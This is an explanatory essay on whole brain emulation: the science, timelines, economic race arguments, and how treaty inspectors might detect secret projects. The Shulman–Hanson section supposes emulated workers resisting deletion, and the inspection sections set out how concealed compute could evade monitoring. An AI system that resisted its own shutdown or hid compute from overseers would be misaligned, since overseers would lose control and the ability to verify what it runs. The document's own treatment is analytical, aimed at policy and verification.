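# Global Control of Digital Brain Emulation and Pressure on States That Refuse It

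## What digital emulation is and how close it stands

Whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, means running a working copy of a brain on a computer. The copy would have the same neurons, connections and signalling rules as the original, so it would behave the same way for the same reasons. Popular writing often calls this "mind uploading". Nobody has yet built a full emulation of any animal, not even of a worm with about 300 neurons. Scientists want one to study disease, test drugs and learn how thought arises from cells. A human emulation would also concern governments, because whoever had one could copy it like any other software. No treaty deals with the technology. Whether states could jointly control it, and what they could do about a state that refused, depends partly on what they would be controlling and how soon it arrives.

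### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough technical survey of the field, takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain when it gets the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does this by carrying out the same internal causal steps as the brain, at some chosen level of biological detail.

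A language model trained on a person's diary picks up the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If someone asks it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the event or report having no memory of it. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain, because many different brains could have produced the same pages.

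The phrase "chosen level of detail" does not specify how much detail is enough. Nobody knows whether a faithful copy needs only neurons and their connections, or also hormones, supporting cells and individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. They treat faithfulness separately, as a matter of degree, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one. A treaty would have to specify which models it restricts, and a government could describe its own project as a simulation to avoid the restrictions.

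Emulation and simulation already sound alike in the news. On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. The team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). One of the project's main instruments, functional MRI, measures blood flow and oxygen and cannot pick out single neurons. However well the twin predicts, it will be a simulation by the definitions above.

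### Recording, mapping and running

To emulate a brain, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal, map the brain's wiring after death, and then build a computer model and tune it until it fits both sets of data.

Recording brain activity has the worst prospects. Researchers can insert electrodes, which catch fast signals from at most a few thousand cells, or engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. The best results are about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, usually at speeds too slow to catch individual signals. In mice, researchers have recorded about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Schons, the survey's project lead, estimates in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human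 brain would require sampling 86 billion neurons 200 times a second. The best current method films a million cells about 20 times a second, which falls short by a factor of more than 800,000.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay extremely hard for the foreseeable future. They hope to do without it by learning, in small animals, how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its behaviour, and then applying that knowledge to large brains for which they have only the structure. Schons calls this approach speculative, but present plans for human emulation probably depend on it.

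Mapping has made much more progress. It produces a connectome, a map of the connections between a brain's neurons. To make one, technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. A newer method swells the tissue with a polymer until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Both methods destroy the brain. The first worm connectome, in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects in small animals cost about $100 per neuron.

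The largest complete map so far covers the entire central nervous system of a male fruit fly. It appears in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* on 3 September. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (2026), by Januszewski and Jain, two of the Google researchers on the project, puts the number of connections at 125 million. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord, which carries commands to the body. *Distributed Control Circuits across a Brain-and-Cord Connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in June, maps the brain and cord together in another adult fly. Before that, researchers had worked with what Rachel Wilson, one of the scientists behind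 the June map, called "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*.

Nobody has mapped a complete mouse connectome. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. The US National Institutes of Health are paying for a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Schons thinks that better tracing software and tissue-swelling have made a full map possible in about five years for $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that it would take up to 17 years and at least $7 billion for human proofreading alone. No team has yet tried the cheaper method on a whole mouse brain. The largest reconstructed piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the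 whole, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

The third step is to run the model. Worm models can already reproduce basic behaviours inside a simulated body. For the fly, a team under Philip Shiu built a model in 2024 from an earlier connectome of about 140,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, lets some of the total leak away over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* follows a very simple rule:

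*w*ᵢⱼ = *g* × *A*ᵢⱼ

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses (contact points) from *j* to *i*, with a minus sign if *j* inhibits its targets, and *g* is a single constant for the whole brain. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the team found *g* by trial and error and gave every neuron the same threshold and delay. Real neurons differ in all these respects, and a connectome does not record the differences. Even so, when the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity that spread through the network matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

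In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a virtual body and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. In the company's video, the fly follows a taste trail towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes much more modest claims than the announcement. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world switch on sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and a handful of output neurons steer the body, whereas a real fly has more than a thousand such neurons running from brain to body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate a walking fly, move the legs. Vision has little effect on what the fly does. Hunger, hormones, learning and plasticity (the way connections change with experience) are largely missing, so the virtual fly cannot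 form a memory.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded within two weeks. Her team attached the *worm's* connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter, in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network might do as well. Shiu conceded in the same article that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly". The criticism is strongest for walking, which depends on the trained controllers. It is weaker for the feeding and grooming responses, which the 2024 model produced without such training.

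Something similar happened on a larger scale in September, when hobbyists used the new male map to make flies "play" video games. Mineault examined the demos whose source code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In most of them, the fly did not really turn sensation into movement, and the maker of the best-known demo admitted that it worked on only one music track.

The only human-scale emulation work so far is a feasibility test. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons at 1/120th of real-time speed, covering about five minutes of simulated brain activity. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan roughly a million times too coarse to show it. The field now lacks biological data, and people to collect it, more than it lacks processing speed, though a full human model would still need something like a large data centre.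 Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

### How long it might take

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, given about $100 million. A first convincing mouse would follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a first human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These estimates are very uncertain. Costs could be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human could take 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay it to the end of the century. The dates are based on trend lines and conversations with experts. They also assume that prices keep falling, because Schons's extrapolation from current costs puts the first human wiring map alone at about $100 billion. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also gave three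 to eight years for small animals and "a few decades" for humans, but one of its scientists co-wrote the 2025 survey, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

The first human emulation on this timetable would be generic. Researchers would assemble it from data on many brains, and it would not carry any one person's memories. Copying a particular individual is a further and more speculative step.

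Advanced AI could shorten this timeline. Many people who follow both fields expect AI that can do most human intellectual work within five to twenty years, well before the late 2040s. Such AI could trace neurons, design experiments and improve the models. Technicians would still have to preserve, swell, stain and scan the tissue, neurons grown for experiments would still need months to mature, and any careful team would test the method on a mouse before destroying a human brain. Together, these steps would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically a year or longer. Plasticity is the main uncertainty in this estimate. No one can yet watch individual synapses change across a living brain over hours and days, so no one knows how many experiments it would take to learn the rules governing those changes.

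Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work so much, because it has dozens of interdependent steps and chemistry limits the speed of many of them. The two sides agree on where the bottleneck lies but disagree about how much it will slow progress. Slow progress would give governments decades to negotiate, while the fast version might leave them about a year between the arrival of such AI and the first human emulation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which dealt with weapons that states had known for generations, took more than four years just to get from signature in January 1993 to entry into force.

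### The political terms

That convention is a treaty, a written agreement that binds only the states that consent to it. Treaties often set up an international organisation, a standing body with its own staff and budget, to run inspections and settle disputes, but these bodies can rarely punish anyone. The power to impose binding penalties on any country belongs to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. The usual penalties are sanctions, meaning trade bans, asset freezes and similar measures short of force. Governments also impose sanctions without the Council, alone or in groups. The veto is a problem for controlling emulation because much of the relevant science is in the United States and China, and either could block penalties.

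Journalists and officials often call a state that defies such rules a "rogue state". American officials popularised the term in the 1990s for countries such as Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which they accused of seeking weapons of mass destruction and supporting terrorism. It has no definition in international law. Critics objected that Washington applied it to adversaries but not to friends that behaved similarly, and that it made very different governments sound equally irrational and impossible to bargain with. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, but the next administration brought it back. The term also fits emulation poorly because no rules exist yet for a state to defy. "Holdout state" is a more neutral term for a state that stays outside the rules or secretly breaks them. The two cases are very different in law, because only a state that has joined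 a treaty breaks a promise by violating it, and other states have firmer legal ground for acting against such a state.

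## Why one country's law may not be enough

A government that opposed human emulation could use its courts and police to enforce a ban at home, but the ban would not stop emulations from running abroad. With most products this hardly matters, since a country that bans a drug does not become poor because its neighbour sells it. Emulation might be an exception, because if it made economies grow much faster, a country that refused it could soon become too weak to maintain its ban.

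### From copying to competition

Carl Shulman set out this worry in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Shulman was a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The argument starts from how easily emulations can be copied. Raising and training a surgeon takes about thirty years, but a copy of an emulated surgeon can start work at once.

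Wages would then fall. As long as an emulated engineer earns more than the rent of the computer it runs on, somebody will make another copy. The extra copies push wages down and computer rents up until an emulation earns just enough to pay for its hardware and bandwidth. Shulman expects most human wages to drop below what a person needs to live on. Total output would rise sharply, because the economy could produce workers as quickly as it produces machines. Shulman, citing the economist Robin Hanson, suggests that economies might double every few weeks or less.

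A humane government would probably want to forbid some of the practices behind this growth. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert moment, wake a copy for a task lasting less than an hour, then delete it and wake another. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold, but it would require an enormous number of deletions. Owners could also try a teaching method or a simulated drug on thousands of copies and keep only the best performers. The emulations that flourished under such treatment would be what Shulman calls superorganisms, groups of copies whose members accept deletion for the sake of shared aims.

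A country that outlawed these practices would grow more slowly than one that allowed them. With its economy doubling in weeks, the permissive country would soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Its rivals could repeal their own laws to keep up, or keep them and be at the mercy of a much stronger state, which might spread its own practices by force. (Shulman adds that a society of replaceable copies would be more willing to risk a nuclear war.) The strict law disappears in both cases. The only solution Shulman sees is a global authority able to restrain the competition itself. Nick Bostrom calls this a "singleton", a world order with a single top decision-making agency that can prevent challenges to its authority.

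Governments already think about AI in similar terms. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares the present to the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and counts deregulation among the foundations of American "dominance". A government that believes this reasoning will behave much as Shulman predicts, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

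### How much rests on the growth rate

Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One permits emulation immediately, while the other waits for a time *D* and, to keep things simple, does not grow at all. If the permissive economy doubles every *T*, then at the end of the wait it is larger by a factor of

2^(*D*/*T*)

If doubling takes a month, a six-month delay produces a 64-fold gap and a one-year delay produces a gap of about 4,000-fold (2¹²). If doubling takes a year, the same delays produce gaps of 1.4-fold and 2-fold.

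| Doubling time | Gap after six months | Gap after one year | Time for a country with 1% of world output to match all the others combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 64-fold | 4,096-fold | about 7 months |
| One year | 1.4-fold | 2-fold | about 7 years |
| Two years | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | about 14 years |

The last column, which assumes that the other countries together grow by 3% a year, matters because a holdout need not be a great power. In the top row, a small state could outweigh the rest of the world before most parliaments could pass a law. In the bottom row, its neighbours would have more than a decade to change their laws, copy the technology or put a stop to it. If the holdout's economy doubled every two years, a four-year delay like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention would open a fourfold gap between it and a strict country, which is painful but leaves the strict country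 time to react. If it doubled every month, four years would give a factor of nearly 300 trillion. Monthly doubling could not last that long, however, because factories, mines and power stations would have to double as well.

The estimate of weeks is partly extrapolated from the very few earlier jumps in growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. Hanson also built a more cautious model in 2001, in which output ends up growing about as fast as computing improves, which was then about 40% a year (the bottom row of the table). Recent forecasts for AI are lower still. RAND, an American research institute, estimated from simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. Added to ordinary growth of 2%, that would double the economy in about 12 years, and a country that abstained would fall to half its rival's size in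 about 19. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress.

These forecasts concern AI, and most of them assume that people remain necessary for much of the work. A cheap, faithful emulation could by definition do any job a person can do at a computer, so growth might well be faster than RAND's figure. Still, doubling every month is an extreme assumption, and unless growth comes close to that rate, Shulman's strict countries have years to respond.

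How far the strict country falls behind depends on whether growth accelerates, as well as on how fast it is. If the strict country gives in after a year and both economies then double every year, it stays at half its rival's size. Coefficient Giving, an American funder, compares accelerating growth to a downhill stretch in a cycle race, where riders a fixed number of seconds apart drift further apart in metres. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025) applies the same idea to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. If growth kept accelerating for long enough, the leading country could end up producing more than 99% of the world's output. However, according to Forethought, the research group that published the analysis, the country would have to try hard to do so, so lax laws alone would not be enough.

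### Hanson's objections

Hanson accepts most of the economics, including the fall in wages, but disagrees about the politics. The two debated this on a blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson expected dozens of projects to compete and technical knowledge to leak between them, leaving the leader perhaps a year ahead. He thought a leading nation might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but could not simply take over.

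Shulman replied that emulations can be put to work on improving emulation. A firm with the first affordable emulation could copy its own engineers instead of hiring more, and every improvement they made would let the same computers run more engineers. In Shulman's notation, *s* is the stock of research done so far, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

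d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

If *e* rises in exact proportion to *s*, research doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware cuts those intervals to a tenth. If *e* rises more slowly, growth slows, and if it rises faster, growth explodes. Nobody knows which case is true. But a government could raise *h* overnight by commandeering the nation's data centres, and Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a firm in private hands.

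Hanson called this an economic confusion. A firm that uses emulated engineers for its own research gives up the income from renting them out, so their work is not free. A good product makes a firm rich without making it uniquely good at research, and rivals can invest too. James Miller, who also took part, added that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money it needed to catch up. These points hold in an ordinary market, but Shulman answered that this market would not be ordinary. The only firm that knew how to make cheap emulations would get far more research for each dollar than anyone else, and lenders could hardly enforce a debt against a borrower that had become more powerful than the courts.

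Hanson returned to the superorganisms in a later post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, and argued that shared values are hard to maintain. Cells in one body cooperate much more closely than members of a species, and firms hold together better than nations. Copies given different jobs would adapt to them and diverge, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned back into one mind. An owner could prevent this by constantly restoring a single saved version, but the resulting workforce would be decent at everything and worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson thinks people can get most of the gains from cooperation more easily through property, contract and trade. A person could even agree before being copied that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer cover its own costs.

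Shulman had already raised a difficulty for this picture in 2008. Suppose a data centre houses millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all expert in the same programming language. A new language replaces it, copies of a programmer called Bob do the work for less, and the Alices can no longer pay for their computers. Under Hanson's rules the owner evicts them, which kills them. If the Alices resist, and find allies among the many other emulations who expect the same fate, the human owners could lose their property. If they accept eviction, somebody has learned how to make whole populations obey even when it means dying, and a government could use the same control to build the unified power that Hanson thinks unlikely. Hanson's contract signed in advance helps a little, but it is hard to be confident that a million Alices would keep to it.

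Hanson probably has the better case on superorganisms, since no large human institution has ever kept its members' values aligned for long. But the argument about national laws depends on cheap copies and fast growth, both of which Hanson accepts, and not on superorganisms. He also wrote that without "global and draconian enforcement" of a ban, the potential wealth would quickly create a sprawling black market. So both men expect people to get around one country's prohibition, but they differ over how bad the result would be.

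Much of that difference depends on whether property rights hold across borders. If they do, citizens of a strict country could invest in a permissive one and grow rich from emulations that their own law forbids. But they would be relying on a foreign government to keep paying them after it no longer needed anything from them. Shulman pointed out that no universal system of property rights exists, and thought that states with nothing to gain from peace would tend to be less peaceful.

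Hanson also objected to how people discuss the subject. In *Total Tech Wars*, a post from the same debate, he argued that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. Governments that hear often enough that emulation is a race for survival will hoard the technology and treat every foreign laboratory as a threat. Miller had described how this might happen, with the American and Chinese militaries both preferring a slower pace but racing anyway. Hanson's warning applies to anyone campaigning for a treaty, because the easiest way to win support is to describe emulation as a decisive weapon. Shulman did not think war was inevitable. He wanted "treaties backed by inspection" because the alternative was to trust the motives of whoever was ahead, and he later suggested that emulations could serve as inspectors.

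### The order of discovery and the security of computers

Both writers treat the speed of the transition as something that can vary. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Peter Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that much of the danger depends on the order in which the parts of the technology arrive. They thought it broadly safer for emulation to come early, while computers are still slow, because the first emulations would then be few and expensive, and society would have time to adjust as prices fell. If the science comes last, after computers have become cheap, people could make a great many copies of the first working emulation almost immediately. Hanson makes the same point in *Total Tech Wars*.

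Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when emulation might arrive and which of the technologies it requires would come last. The model draws random dates for sufficient hardware, for scanning and for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a running model, and emulation arrives once all three are available. Over 100,000 runs, hardware came last in 56%, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The median date, among the runs in which emulation arrived, was 2064. If hardware comes last, the world gets plenty of warning, since working emulations of small animals would already exist. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough can come suddenly after years of apparent stagnation, and in some runs a million dollars buys billions of emulations on the first day. Sandberg warned that the inputs were largely guesses, and changing them can change the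 results considerably. With a different set of data on past computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% of the runs and hardware in only 32%.

Running a human emulation in real time would take perhaps the computing capacity of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At about $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with roughly $200 for a senior professional. If someone solved the biology tomorrow, emulated labour would be too expensive for wide use, and no country would lose much by banning it. But Schons does not expect a human emulation before the late 2040s. If the cost of computing halved every two years until 2048, the hourly price would be about $20, and emulations would undercut skilled workers from the start. If it halved every three years, the price would be about $250, close to the professional's wage. Because missing biological data currently holds the field back more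 than slow processors do, the abrupt scenario, in which emulations are cheap when they first arrive, deserves more weight than it has in Sandberg's main result.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggested, more tentatively, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then be available at the start. If scanning comes last, a handful of brains might serve as templates for nearly all emulations, and whoever picked them would have great influence. In one of Shulman's 2008 scenarios, a national project scans only people of proven loyalty.

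Eckersley and Sandberg also linked the danger to computer security, which weapons treaties have rarely had to deal with. Someone who steals an emulation's file gets a trained worker, and can run thousands more by hijacking a data centre. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can reliably protect their processor time, but expect it to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal. A government that could lose much of its workforce to a hacker overnight would have reason to fear its rivals and perhaps to strike first.

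Whether openness helps also depends on computer security. If computers are secure, publishing the methods and software lets many groups build emulations at about the same time, so no one gets a long lead, but if they are insecure, publication may help thieves. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively judged that secure computers were more likely and recommended open research. Openness would ease the race that worries Shulman, but it would also give every holdout the instructions for building emulations. A national ban would then depend entirely on controlling equipment, which a country can do only in its own territory.

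### If AI gets there first

All of this assumes that emulation is the technology that makes labour cheap, which now looks unlikely. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, reports that emulations will probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever builds them. By then AI would already supply minds that owners can copy at will, probably more cheaply, because much of the brain has nothing to do with office work. The chips needed for one emulation today could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

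This weakens the competition argument more than anything in Hanson's replies does. A country that banned human emulation but used AI freely would lose very little output, so it would face little pressure to repeal the ban. Holdouts would still have reasons to emulate particular people. A ruler might want thousands of copies of a trusted officer, or hope to outlive his own body. Such motives are narrower than the pursuit of growth, and threats of lost trade may do less to change them.

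Shulman's logic would still apply to the race for AI, and the outcome of that race would affect emulation. If one country outgrew the rest, as Davidson thinks possible, its law on emulation might be enough to control it worldwide. An agreement to halt advanced AI would have the opposite effect, because emulations would become the obvious substitute and the economic reward for developing them would return. Any treaty restricting AI would therefore have to address emulation too.

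In 2026 some critics argued that research on emulation does harm long before it succeeds. Before scientists could emulate a whole brain, they would learn to reproduce parts of one, such as the rules by which neurons learn. AI companies could use those parts to build more capable systems that lack whatever makes people humane. The results of such a large project would be very difficult to keep secret. Many researchers hope to use machine learning to fill the gaps in the biology, but this would make the product more capable without making it more human. The critics are less worried about plain wiring maps, which do not reveal how the brain learns.

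Other researchers see emulation as a comparatively safe route to powerful AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists three reasons given by Bostrom: people already know how to reason about human minds, an emulation should inherit human motives, and the expensive scanning would slow the transition. The review also cites a workshop that rated emulation as potentially neuroscience's most valuable contribution to AI safety, but also the least feasible. These benefits require a complete and faithful emulation, while the harm critics describe could come from partial success, which is much more likely.

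It is unclear how large that harm would be. AI has advanced very quickly with little help from neuroscience, and a rough calculation suggests that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring general AI forward by about a day. If such AI arrives within the next few years, partial brain models will come too late to speed it up. If AI stalls and further progress depends on ideas from the brain, the critics have a much stronger case. But a law against running human emulations would not address the problem, because the useful discoveries would come from studying mice and single neurons and would reach every country once published. To prevent that, governments would have to restrict ordinary neuroscience, including work that doctors need.

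## What inspectors could find and count

A secret emulation project would have to preserve a brain, scan it, turn the images into a wiring map, store the result and run it. Outsiders would easily notice some of these steps but would probably miss others. Many of the figures for a human brain come from rough calculations that one author published in 2026. These figures are mostly scaled up from present laboratory methods and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

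### Preserving and scanning a brain

Preservation takes little more than a surgical team, pumps and common chemicals. Nectome, a small American company, washes the blood out of the brain and replaces it with a fixative, a chemical that locks the tissue in place. A blog post on the company's research, *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026), reports that the process must begin within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, before clots block the vessels, so the team must be waiting when the person dies. Nectome was recently selling the procedure for as little as $20,000, according to *Nectome All That I Know*, an account of a visit to the company.

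A preserved brain is not suspicious in itself. Nearly 6,000 people have given tissue to a single university collection, which supports about 50 research projects at a time, according to OHSU's *Oregon Brain Bank*. Such banks usually collect brains hours after death, which is too late to meet Nectome's standard, so a perfectly fixed brain would stand out under a microscope, but inspectors would first have to know which brain to examine.

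Scanning is a much larger undertaking. At present speeds, imaging a human brain would take about 190,000 machine-years with electron microscopes, or about 900,000 with the tissue-swelling method and its current light microscopes. Faster light microscopes exist, and if someone can make them work with the best swelling chemistry, the figure drops to about 16,000. To finish in one year, a project would then need 16,000 microscopes, which would fill a hall the size of nine football pitches if each took up four square metres. Manufacturers worldwide now make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. The project would also need 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers to cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and spend at least an hour and a half handling each.

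The tissue itself needs almost no room. After swelling sixteenfold, a block measures 1.6 centimetres along each side, and the 6,500 blocks in preparation at any moment would come to about 27 litres. (The 2026 calculation gives 25 to 30 cubic metres, apparently because its author took 16 millimetres for 16 centimetres.) The microscopes and the people who run them are what an outsider would see, and their number depends on how much of a hurry the owner is in:

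microscopes × years = 16,000

A state willing to wait ten years would need 1,600 microscopes and perhaps 100 to 200 workers. It could spread them over several ordinary research institutes, because each block of tissue can be scanned separately and fixed tissue can be stored. The world currently takes several years to produce 1,600 of these microscopes, but they are fairly simple, and a determined government could build its own from lasers, cameras and motorised stages. The first scan will therefore look like a factory operation mainly if whoever runs it is trying to finish before a rival.

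Export records might reveal purchases of microscopes. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), added new categories of semiconductor equipment to its licensing list in September 2024, and American rules now cover some scanning electron microscopes designed for imaging chips. Covered instruments must, among other things, position a sample to within 30 nanometres and stitch together very large images, both of which are also useful for mapping brains. The rules do not cover microscopes designed for biology or the light microscopes that would make a human scan affordable. A control body would have to write a new category for these.

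### From images to a file

The raw images of one human brain would take up about one zettabyte (10²¹ bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues put the world's entire digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. Existing methods can compress these images more than a hundredfold without spoiling the tracing of neurons, which would leave about 10 exabytes. Storing that would still take about 330,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, and an order that large is hard to hide.

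A team could save space by deleting each day's images after tracing them, and about 900 drives would then hold a day's work. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect early teams to keep much of the raw data, because no one knows which details a faithful emulation needs and no one can scan the same brain twice. Later teams will know what they can delete, so they will need less storage and their projects will be harder to spot.

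Tracing the neurons will leave few distinctive signs. In the piece of human brain that researchers have partly checked, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, a year's work for 150 million people. Software will have to do it, and from outside a data centre the work would look like any other image analysis.

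The finished map, which includes the wiring, the connection strengths and the other values needed to run the model, would take up perhaps 3 to 5 petabytes, roughly 1/250,000 the size of the raw images. It would fit on 100 to 170 drives, which two people could load into a van. Someone could also send the data abroad in about five weeks over an ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second.

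Once one good scan exists, a state that obtains the file can skip every step that needs a factory. It would still need a working model of how neurons behave, but that is also software, and someone who can steal the scan can probably steal the model too. Inspectors could not prove that a state had deleted its copy, because a government that handed over 170 drives might have kept copies of them. A treaty that came into force after the first scan would have to rely almost entirely on controlling the computers.

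### Running the copy

The 2026 calculations put one human emulation, running in real time, at 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Memory sets this number. The chips must hold the current state of every connection, whether or not anything is happening there, so the number of chips *N* is

*N* = *S* / *m*

where *S* is the size of that state and *m* is the fast memory on one chip, 80 gigabytes for an H100. A state of 1 petabyte needs about 12,500 chips, and one of 3.5 petabytes needs about 44,000. The arithmetic alone would occupy only about 5,000.

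These figures depend on two shortcuts. The software updates a connection only when a signal arrives, and in all but the highest estimate it drops the weakest connections, a step nobody has tested in a realistic brain model. If the software had to update every connection at every step, it would need 400,000 to a million chips. The uncertainty about how much biological detail matters is larger still. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for a human brain.

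In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) works out what it would take to hide 20,000 H100 chips in the United States. The paper is about secret AI training, but brain emulations would run on the same machines. The chips would draw about 32 megawatts around the clock, as much as 26,000 homes. If the load had to stay below a fifth of its host's electricity consumption to escape notice, only about fifty industrial sites could hide it. These are refineries, steel mills, chip factories and similar plants that regulators already know well.

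Satellites can also pick out sites of this size by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Finding data centres across a whole country is harder than recognising them in photographs. Epoch AI, a research group that maps AI data centres from permits and satellite images, acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it often overlooks sites under 100 megawatts. That much power could run about three emulations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected if the owner tried to hide them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about data centres on the seabed and in disused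 mines, though cable-laying ships and fabrication yards would probably reveal an underwater site during construction.

An owner may not need to hide the building, because an emulation could run inside a large data center that also does other work. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one Google site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and will hold 904,000 by late 2028. An emulation would use a tenth of that site's computing capacity today and about a fiftieth in late 2028.

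Emulation is easier to find than AI training in one respect, because its chips have to be closer together. Developers can split a training run among small groups of chips in different cities, which work independently and exchange results only occasionally, every 38 minutes in one project. In the 2026 calculations, the chips running a brain must synchronise every tenth of a millisecond, the time light takes to travel about 20 kilometres through optical fibre. Software could loosen this limit somewhat, since signals between distant brain regions take several milliseconds, but a real-time emulation could hardly be spread across a continent.

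A slow brain emulation might escape inspectors. If it ran at a hundredth of normal speed, its chips would have a hundred times longer to exchange signals, and its owner might keep most of the brain's state in ordinary server memory. A draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of memory on AI chips. Parshall notes that the draft sets no limit on ordinary memory, which a treaty on emulation would need.

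### What cheaper chips would change

All these figures would apply if someone solved the biology tomorrow. The table shows how the signs become weaker as each emulation needs less hardware, using Parshall's figure of about 1.6 kilowatts per H100, including cooling.

| H100-equivalents per emulation | Power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 32 MW | Cooling towers on a small building, and a load that few sites could mask |
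| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | Rooftop chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 160 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 26 kW | A steady load, smaller than the average use of some 943,000 US commercial buildings |

If the cost of computing halves every three years, hardware equal to 20,000 of today's H100s will cost as much in 2048 as about 125 cost now. If it halves every two years, the figure is about ten. Schons expects the first human emulation around then, so it might run in a container or a back office from the start.

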